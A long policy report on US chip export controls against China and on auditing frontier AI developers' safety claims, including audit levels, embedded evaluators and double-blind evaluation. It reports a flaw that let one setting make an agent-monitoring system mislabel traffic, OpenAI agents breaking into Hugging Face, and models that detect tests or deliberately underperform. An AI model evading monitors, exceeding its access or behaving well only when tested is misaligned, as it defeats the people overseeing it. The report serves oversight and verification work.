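ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, although they may be slower and Chinese firms could not quickly make enough of them. Banning foreign versions would probably cause some disruption for a few years but give Chinese toolmakers a larger market. That is an argument for dropping the automatic ban on cryogenic etching tools if Chinese firms are close to matching them.

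Controls on lithography could hold China back for longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, SMIC widely uses immersion machines from ASML and Japan's Nikon on its 7-nanometre lines, and China has no equivalent that it can use for volume manufacturing. The Chinese company SMEE has an immersion machine, but no one has confirmed that any factory uses it in production.

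Ball answers the objection by arguing that China already intends to catch up within several years, whatever the allies sell it. If so, selling it machines would help it make advanced chips now without persuading it to stop trying to build its own machines. This argument is persuasive about Beijing's plans but less so about individual factories, which have often preferred foreign tools when they could get them. Controls on subcomponents matter here because they also make it harder to build Chinese replacements for those tools.

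## Have the controls slowed China's AI?

The controls have left China with far fewer advanced AI chips than its companies want, even after smuggling. It is harder to tell whether the controls have made Chinese models worse. The best Chinese models trail American ones by months, but nobody knows how big the gap would be if China could buy chips freely. The shortage probably has the most effect on how many people and programs can use a model at once.

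### How many chips China can make

In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) put American chip production in 2026 at about 6.89 million "B300-equivalents" and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2% as much. The B300 is one of Nvidia's best chips. Both figures come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published to argue against selling China a cut-down version of the B300.

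A B300-equivalent is a unit of processing power, not a physical chip. IFP converts a chip to this unit by dividing its total processing performance (TPP) by the B300's, which is about 60,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it counts as roughly a quarter of a B300. Other researchers usually use the H100 as their unit. In H100-equivalents, the American figure is 26.1 million and Huawei's is about 235,000 to 606,000.

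IFP had to estimate American production indirectly. It used Nvidia's expected revenue and average prices to estimate the company's 2025 chip sales, then assumed that the total stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3 times in 2026. That gave 4.34 million B300-equivalents for Nvidia. Nvidia had about 63% of TSMC's packaging capacity, so IFP divided by 0.63 to cover every American designer, which gives a total of about 6.9 million. If the stock only doubled, the total would be about 5.3 million.

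"American production" here means chips that American companies design, including those made in Taiwan, and IFP assumes that a quarter go to buyers in other countries. Huawei's range comes from two forecasts. Bloomberg expected the company's output to rise from 95,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to fall from 146,000 to 62,000.

Both forecasts now look too low. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 880,000 H100-equivalents that year, 45% above the top of IFP's range, but that Nvidia alone would produce 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's because it makes about one chip for every four of Nvidia's, and each has about a seventh of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the share is only 6%.

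Memory seems to be the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon be able to make processors in large numbers, but Chinese firms still make little high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 depend on smuggled memory or on Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the United States restricted it. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

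Huawei's plans show the same pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that Huawei's roadmap made its 2026 chip less powerful than its best existing one. The likely reason, according to Epoch AI, is that many of the older chip's processors reportedly came from TSMC, while the new chip relies much more on SMIC. Larger processors are more likely to contain a defect, which would explain why Huawei cut the area of each from about 665 square millimetres to 400.

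These comparisons cover theoretical performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts in H100-equivalents, but cautions that counting operations per second is not enough. Software also affects performance, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. The real gap is therefore probably wider than the theoretical one.

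Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint, according to Feith. They could be exaggerating to win subsidies, but black-market prices support their claim. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one broker's shipment, worth about $50 million at ordinary prices, sold for $103 million. Chinese companies would not pay double if they could easily get the chips some other way.

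Chinese hardware shows signs of progress. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this as still needing a technical check. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can train a very large model, but China could still have too few of them.

### How many chips get through

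Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the high end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch based this figure on two estimates. For the export side, it started with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers by how much each one sells, and got 700,000.

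Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, prosecutors say employees of the server maker Super Micro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having arrived. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

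The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted. The US government has opened a criminal investigation but had announced no charges against the company as of November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

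Other researchers have reached similar figures, though not independently. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk built its estimate on that number, and Epoch AI based part of its method on CNAS's.

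Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could come from customs officers classifying goods differently, and some of the servers may be those that prosecutors allege Super Micro's employees diverted.

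A larger figure is less useful because it may include lawful sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites analysts who think more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. For much of that time, Nvidia could legally sell China downgraded chips such as the H20.

Huawei also got around the controls by ordering processors from TSMC through front companies. IFP puts the total at 2.9 million through 2024, enough for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if Huawei could get the memory for them. This may be a bigger leak than all the smuggled Nvidia chips. It also means Huawei's production so far overstates what China can make by itself.

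Chinese companies have also had legal or arguably legal ways to get advanced chips. Feith told the Senate that the Trump administration appears to have let subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's best chips when it stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Nobody has published a good count of these purchases. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026. Because Nvidia sorts these customers by headquarters, the figure may include chips that never entered China.

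Cloud rental is equally hard to count. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes it because it was generally legal for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until BIS issued its new rule in November 2026. China therefore has access to more computing power than the chips inside the country provide.

### Why small leaks matter

China makes so few AI chips that smuggling even a small share of American output would add greatly to its supply. IFP expected Chinese firms to produce about 167,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. If smugglers diverted 4% of American output, the share IFP inferred from CNAS's 2024 estimate, they would bring in another 276,000. China would then have more than two and a half times as much new computing power as it could make at home.

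The table gives IFP's estimates of how much new AI computing power American companies would get in 2026 for each unit that China got. The lower rows assume that Washington let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of the B300. The ranges depend on whether chipmakers could increase production to meet Chinese demand.

| Scenario | American units per Chinese unit |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 |
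| No exports, 4% of chips smuggled | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 |

The exact ratios are uncertain. In a separate analysis of older Nvidia chips, IFP estimated the American advantage without exports or smuggling at 21 to 49 times, depending on the number format used to measure performance. But even large errors would not change the order of the scenarios, in which smuggling weakens the controls considerably and open sales would weaken them much more.

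### Catching smugglers

Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles, allegedly smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where American sellers could send such chips without a licence, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). With the usual eight chips in each server, that is about $35,000 a chip, which is close to the normal price and so would not have alerted the seller.

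Lui allegedly shipped the servers in 2023 and 2024, but agents did not arrest him until October 2026. An arrest may deter other smugglers, but it does not recover chips that someone in China has been using for two years.

Inspections can fail too. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen described smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* finds a similar pattern in court records, with respectable-looking companies, relabelled goods and stops in Southeast Asia.

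By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. Business Today also reports the government's claim that penalties in export control cases had risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. These figures show more enforcement, but not what share of smugglers the government catches.

CSIS thinks BIS has too few people and tools to follow chips through global supply chains. It recommends more investigators, better data analysis and officials posted in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. A system that checks the location of Nvidia's chips could do some of the work. CSIS estimates that it would cost less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is small compared with a $2.5 billion smuggling case. Investigators would still have to find out why a chip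 had stopped responding, since data centres often leave chips switched off or disconnected from the internet.

Some of the weakness comes from policy rather than staffing, since more inspectors would not help much with sales that the rules still allow. In 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. According to Feith, the department shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, and additions to the list in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade.

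### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests. This gap is between open and closed models, not China and the United States, but Lambert (2026) points out in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that by early 2026 all the open models people regarded as serious rivals to the frontier came from Chinese companies. The UK AI Security Institute, looking only at cyber tasks, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind.

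Chinese models may be further behind than they appear on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train their models on, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private tests. If Epoch's index understated the gap as much, the lag would be closer to eight months. Part of the difference may be testing error, though, because some services that host open models run them badly.

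Even so, Chinese models have become useful for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. But they think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two leading open-weight models of summer 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products so profitable.

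This short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, though people who oppose them often treat it as proof. Measuring their effect would require comparing it with the lag that would exist if China could have bought any chip it liked. Chinese developers might then have caught up with American ones or overtaken them, in which case the controls are responsible for the whole four months. Or they might still be four months behind for other reasons, in which case the controls have made no difference to their best models.

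One would also expect a short lag if the controls worked slowly and leaked. Chinese developers could train on chips they had bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. They could also copy from a rival through what Feith calls a distillation attack, in which a developer sends the rival's model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. This lets a follower catch up without repeating all the leader's experiments, and chip controls do little to prevent it.

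Meta's experience suggests that chips alone don't determine the quality of a company's models. Lambert notes that the leading open models used to come almost always from Meta's Llama family. Meta is one of five companies that together own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and export controls didn't stop it from buying more. Chinese companies with far fewer chips still overtook it in open models, though Meta may have had other priorities.

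Changes in the lag over time would be better evidence. If the controls matter, the lag should grow as China's older chips wear out and new American models need more computing power, unless leaks grow too.

### What a few months would buy

Suppose a new American model can find and exploit a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use. Its developer immediately gives defenders access, and they take 60 days to find the flaw and write a patch. Every 30 days after that, half of the hospitals still unprotected install the patch. A Chinese open-weight model with the same ability then appears, and criminals download it.

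If the Chinese model arrives within two months of the American one, the repair isn't ready and all 1,000 hospitals are exposed. If it arrives after four months (120 days), hospitals have had 60 days to install the repair and 250 are still exposed. If it arrives after seven months (210 days), about 31 are.

If the controls are responsible for just one of the four months, then without them the Chinese model would have arrived after 90 days, when 500 hospitals were exposed. Even that one month would have protected 250 hospitals.

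If defenders had to wait 60 days for access to the American model, the repair would be ready only on day 120, and the four-month lead would protect no one. The example also assumes that criminals can't steal or misuse the American model in the meantime.

### How widely China can use AI

If two countries have equally good models, the one with more computing power can get more work out of them. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, the United States could run about seven copies of a model for every one China ran. This advantage is much smaller than IFP's 31 to 1, partly because Epoch's figure covers several years in which China could still buy many chips legally.

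Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China's six leading AI companies also earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue is a poor measure of use, because Chinese companies often charge less and give their open-weight models away. Anyone abroad can run those models on their own chips, so Chinese AI can spread widely even if China has little computing power to spare. The shortage matters more for services that Chinese companies run themselves, and for any government project that needs thousands of agents working at once.

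### Would selling more chips hold Huawei back?

Opponents argue that the controls helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware). CSIS says Beijing has also used the controls to justify large investments in other Chinese chip designers, such as Biren and Moore Threads.

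Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. This and Ball's similar point about chipmaking equipment are better evidence of Beijing's plans than of what individual companies would buy.

IFP's reply is stronger. Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand at home, so a buyer that gets Nvidia chips will usually take Huawei's as well. American sales would therefore add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. This depends on Huawei staying short of supplies, because Nvidia sales would hurt it more once it had unsold chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

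Sacks's related argument, that selling American chips keeps China dependent on them, has some basis. Chinese developers have strong reasons to keep training on Nvidia chips because their programs and habits depend on Nvidia's software tools. A few more years without those chips would push them to improve Huawei's tools.

But China will depend on American chips only if Beijing lets its companies buy them. Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, and Beijing discouraged or blocked both. IFP expects the Chinese government to keep reserving some customers for domestic chips whatever the United States does. If Beijing did accept American chips, it could stockpile them, as Chinese factories did with foreign chipmaking equipment, and would then be much less vulnerable to a later ban.

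### Can better methods replace chips?

Chatham House argues that hardware controls don't account for how AI now improves. Developers can get more from the same chips with better algorithms and more careful use of memory, and DeepSeek built highly competitive models at far lower cost than American companies. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but doesn't think this will stop them.

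DeepSeek is weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips because, according to CSIS, it used a mixture of Nvidia chips from before the ban, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware. American developers can also copy published methods and apply them to many more chips. If a new technique doubles what every chip can do in both countries, a seven-to-one advantage stays the same. More chips also help developers find such techniques. IFP thinks frontier companies now use most of their development computing power for internal research rather than for training the models they release.

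The objection is much more convincing for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability. A model that can break into a hospital's computer network is dangerous even if American developers have a better one. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to build a model at that level, and eventually China will have enough. The controls can delay this but probably can't prevent it.

### Do lost sales weaken American research?

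Chip companies argue that profits from China pay for the research that keeps them ahead. China provided about 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, according to IFP, and 8% in mid-2026. If chipmakers could expand production, IFP's middle scenario for B30A sales would bring China's share to 35%, so the controls may be costing Nvidia a lot of money.

It is less clear that the controls are reducing Nvidia's research. As long as TSMC's packaging and the supply of memory limit production, Nvidia can usually sell elsewhere the chips it can't sell in China. The company was still worth around $4 trillion in November 2026, and one that rich is unlikely to cancel a promising design for lack of cash. As with ASML, that would change if demand outside China fell.

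American companies could also lose customers outside China because of the controls. CSIS worries that buyers in Europe and the Middle East will distrust chips that report their location. It compares the chips to the F-35 fighter, which several European governments have reconsidered partly because of American control over its software. Buyers of AI chips have fewer good alternatives than buyers of fighters for now, but they could help fund new ones. That gives Washington a reason to keep any tracking requirement narrow and predictable.

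## What would an audit of a developer's safety claims examine?

An auditor would test the model and check the safeguards around it, the security of its weights and how the company decides what to release. The value of the findings depends mostly on how much access the auditor has. A few weeks of querying a model can rule out only glaring problems. To rule out deliberate deception, an auditor would need continuous access to almost everything the company does, and nobody has managed that yet.

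The fullest account of the method is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Dean Ball is a coauthor, though the coauthors don't all endorse every claim in it. Brundage, the lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI. When the paper came out, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants to stop AI companies from evaluating themselves, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI runs trial audits but doesn't aim to become an audit firm, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*.

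### Why testing the model is not enough

An auditor's findings can be correct for the thing they examined but not for the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may guard its best-known product well but run an internal tool with wider permissions and fewer checks. It may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may help with them when software breaks the job into small steps. The company may also protect its public service but leave the model's weights on a poorly secured server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

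OpenAI's agents were still in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an audit limited to released products would have missed them.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance. Records of chip use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Reviewing governance includes checking who can approve a release and whether staff follow the written rules. The proposed audits cover risks ranging from deliberate misuse and theft to an agent deleting important files or a user becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. They exclude broader social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

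### Auditing one claim from start to finish

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. An auditor could apply Brundage's method to that judgement.

The auditor would first define the claim precisely, including which version of the model it covers and what counts as help with a novel weapon. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so "the model is safe" would be too vague to check. The auditor would commit to the questions, measures and pass mark in advance, so that nobody could change the pass mark after seeing the results.

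The auditor then needs a standard to judge the claims against. Anthropic's own threshold is the obvious one, but the auditor should also consider the law and other companies' best practices. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as evidence, since a high score on written questions is much weaker evidence than success in a laboratory.

The auditor would next ask for access to a version of the model with its safety filters off, to see what it could do if the filters failed. They would also want Anthropic's own test results and the records of its decision. Some of this material is dangerous, because a good set of biology questions and answers could help an attacker, so the auditor might have to work in Anthropic's offices on the company's laptops. If Anthropic refused a request without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors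 do.

The auditor would then test the model with private questions, which Anthropic should not view, keep or train on. Biology specialists would try to get the model to show abilities that a standard test misses.

Interviews might reveal how Anthropic weighed a borderline result, which a test can't. The auditor could ask who made the judgement, whether anyone disagreed and how close the release date was. Brundage and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can lead a company to narrow a safety team's review or push it to approve a product early.

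The draft report would give the audit's scope, level of confidence, conclusions and reasoning, and would list any access that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic could correct factual errors and respond to criticism, and the auditor would record the company's objections. Anthropic could also repair faults before publication, which is good for safety. But a report that described only the repaired system would make the company look more careful than it had been, so the auditor should list the serious faults as well as the repairs.

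Anthropic's board would receive the whole report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

### How much confidence each level justifies

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can catch | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Glaring failures | $300,000 to $600,000 |
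| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; logs, decision records and staff | Carelessness and selective reporting | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

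At the first level, the auditor of the Mythos 5 claim would question the model for a few weeks and take much of what Anthropic said about its own work on trust. The auditor could honestly conclude only that, in three weeks, they found no sign that the model could reliably help design a novel weapon. A more skilled questioner might still find such a sign. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit.

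At the second level, the auditor would rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They would rerun a sample of Anthropic's biology tests, check that the model tested is the one customers use, and examine the model's internal workings for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on the tests. This could catch a company that had reported only its most reassuring results, but probably not one that had hidden a more dangerous version of the model.

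At the third level, Anthropic would have to account for its computing power closely enough to rule out a large secret training run, such as one on virology data. At the fourth level, auditors would assume that the company may be cheating skillfully. Several independent teams would make unannounced visits, take apart sample chips to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

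They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second for the most advanced. In January, they expected the second level to be practical by mid-2026 and the third and fourth no earlier than 2027.

Even a fourth-level audit could not establish that a real attacker would fail, though it could establish that Anthropic had been honest and thorough. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices still left a wide range of possible effects. An auditor can check whether a company describes such uncertainty fairly, but usually can't remove it.

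### What access outsiders have had

Until recently, most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation with more access. In March 2026, an employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an evaluator who could only question the finished model would almost certainly have missed it.

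After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied transcripts of the agents' actions and asked for a fuller set when the first proved inadequate. But they could not question the model involved or directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their work covered a single incident, so it is weak evidence about the rest of OpenAI's controls.

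AVERI's trial with Google dealt with how to test a model without showing the developer the questions or giving the evaluator the model's weights. A developer that sees the questions might train on them, even by accident, which would make later scores less meaningful. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who has peeked at the exam. But if the developer gives the evaluator its weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable property.

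Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* how the trial avoided both risks. They ran the test in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The hardware also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Before sending anything, each side can check that fingerprint to confirm that the software won't pass that side's secrets to the other.

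Google then sent in the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI sent in prompts about topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve set that no model had processed. The model answered inside the enclave, and AVERI decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the evaluators never saw the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated the tests.

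The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the word "double-blind" suggests. The protection can fail if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. Google's services verified the fingerprint, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's proprietary code. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, disclose these limits but give no scores for the model. The trial is good evidence that the technique can work on a real commercial model, whereas a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British institute used only public material. The Google trial covered only one model, though, and AVERI did not examine how Google makes decisions about safety.

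### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee and usually work in the developer's offices. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level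 access* reports, citing TechCrunch.

These are strong terms, but only METR has them. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest. Its reviews are narrow, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. The evaluator with the most relevant expertise for a claim like the one about Mythos 5 may therefore have the least freedom to contradict the company.

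On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. If a developer ignored a serious finding, the evaluators would take it to the board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body. Charnock and colleagues also suggest ways to reassure nervous developers, including a clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, though that clause would defeat much of the purpose of the assessments.

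When assessment is voluntary, a company can refuse to let evaluators in and so avoid the risk of bad publicity and lawsuits over what they might find. This is a good argument for making audits compulsory.

### Marking a company against its own rules

Critics say it is circular to audit a company against rules it wrote, and the Mythos 5 claim illustrates their point. An auditor could confirm that the model was below Anthropic's threshold even if Anthropic had set the threshold too high. The public would then read a clean report about a model that could, without its safeguards, significantly help a well-funded attacker.

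This is why Brundage and colleagues want outside standards as well. But they acknowledge that there are few to apply, because existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy without specifying much about what it must contain. They mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and leave private bodies to work out how developers should stay below it.

Until someone writes such standards, the objection largely holds for judgments about whether a threshold is safe. It is weaker for factual disputes, because an auditor needs no outside standard to find that a company skipped a test it said it had run.

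### Auditors who depend on their clients

Financial auditing is the closest precedent, and Brundage and colleagues treat it partly as a warning. For years, outside auditors approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts, and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out to be missing.

An auditor who earns most of their income from a few large clients has a strong financial reason not to upset them. Other industries often consider a firm's independence threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below that because there are so few frontier developers. Paying the auditor the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve the problem, since they may still hope for more work next year.

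An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer, because it needs the developer's permission to examine anything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. But Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators, and letting companies choose their auditors has caused trouble in other industries. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, whose main business is consulting, a service that financial auditors must keep strictly separate from their audit work.

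Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke the credentials of those who fell short. They also want a way to pay auditors that doesn't go through the companies under audit, and hope to see progress on this by the end of 2026.

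The comparison with finance has limits. Accountants have detailed rules and can ask a bank to confirm an account balance, but no outside institution can confirm how dangerous a model is. Even in finance, after decades of practice, the public still believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Accountants call this the expectations gap. A clean first-level report on an AI company would invite the same misunderstanding.

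### Ball's independent verification organisations

In June 2026 Ball proposed independent verification organisations to check AI developers. The idea fits his objection to letting officials decide which models companies may release. It is also similar to the system in the paper he co-wrote, where private auditors check developers and government oversees the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues give two main reasons for this division. Governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts in a field that changes so fast, and private auditors prevent any one institution from gaining too much power over AI. Under their proposal, government would still set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

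That last part matters most because, if developers could choose among several verifiers, the most lenient might win the most business. A public authority able to shut down a bad verifier would make this less likely. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX are a warning, because American regulators had let the company do much of its own safety certification.

### Too few auditors, too little time

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the problems they miss will be in material they had no time to read.

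He is probably right that six people can't cover the whole company, but they can still find important flaws, as one person did in three weeks in March. The shortage of staff would matter more under a law that covered every frontier developer at once. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to pull staff from other work, such as testing models before release.

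Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors and letting lead auditors hire specialist subcontractors. They also warn that requiring more audits than qualified people can do would encourage auditors to cut corners. A mandate that started with a few companies and expanded slowly would reduce that risk.

Audits can also go out of date quickly. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double more than twice between annual audits. And a company can change a filter or give a model a new tool in an afternoon.

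The proposal is to check different things at different intervals. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release as it happens and use software to watch for changes in the model's behaviour. Each finding would apply only to a stated version and setup, and would lapse if the company changed either significantly. This should work well for changes the auditor can see, but the auditor depends on the company to report the others, at least below the third level.

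### Models that recognise a test

Drew writes in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that AI models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass an evaluation and still cause harm after release.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested. In the Google trial, the company could not see AVERI's prompts, but the model had to process them, and even an unfamiliar prompt can look like a test.

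Auditors with deeper access can look inside the model for signs that it is holding back, or compare its behaviour under test with records of its ordinary use. An embedded evaluator can read those records inside the company. None of these methods is certain to work. An auditor at the first level can use few of them, so a good result at that level is weak evidence about a model that can recognise tests.

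### Small and open-weight developers

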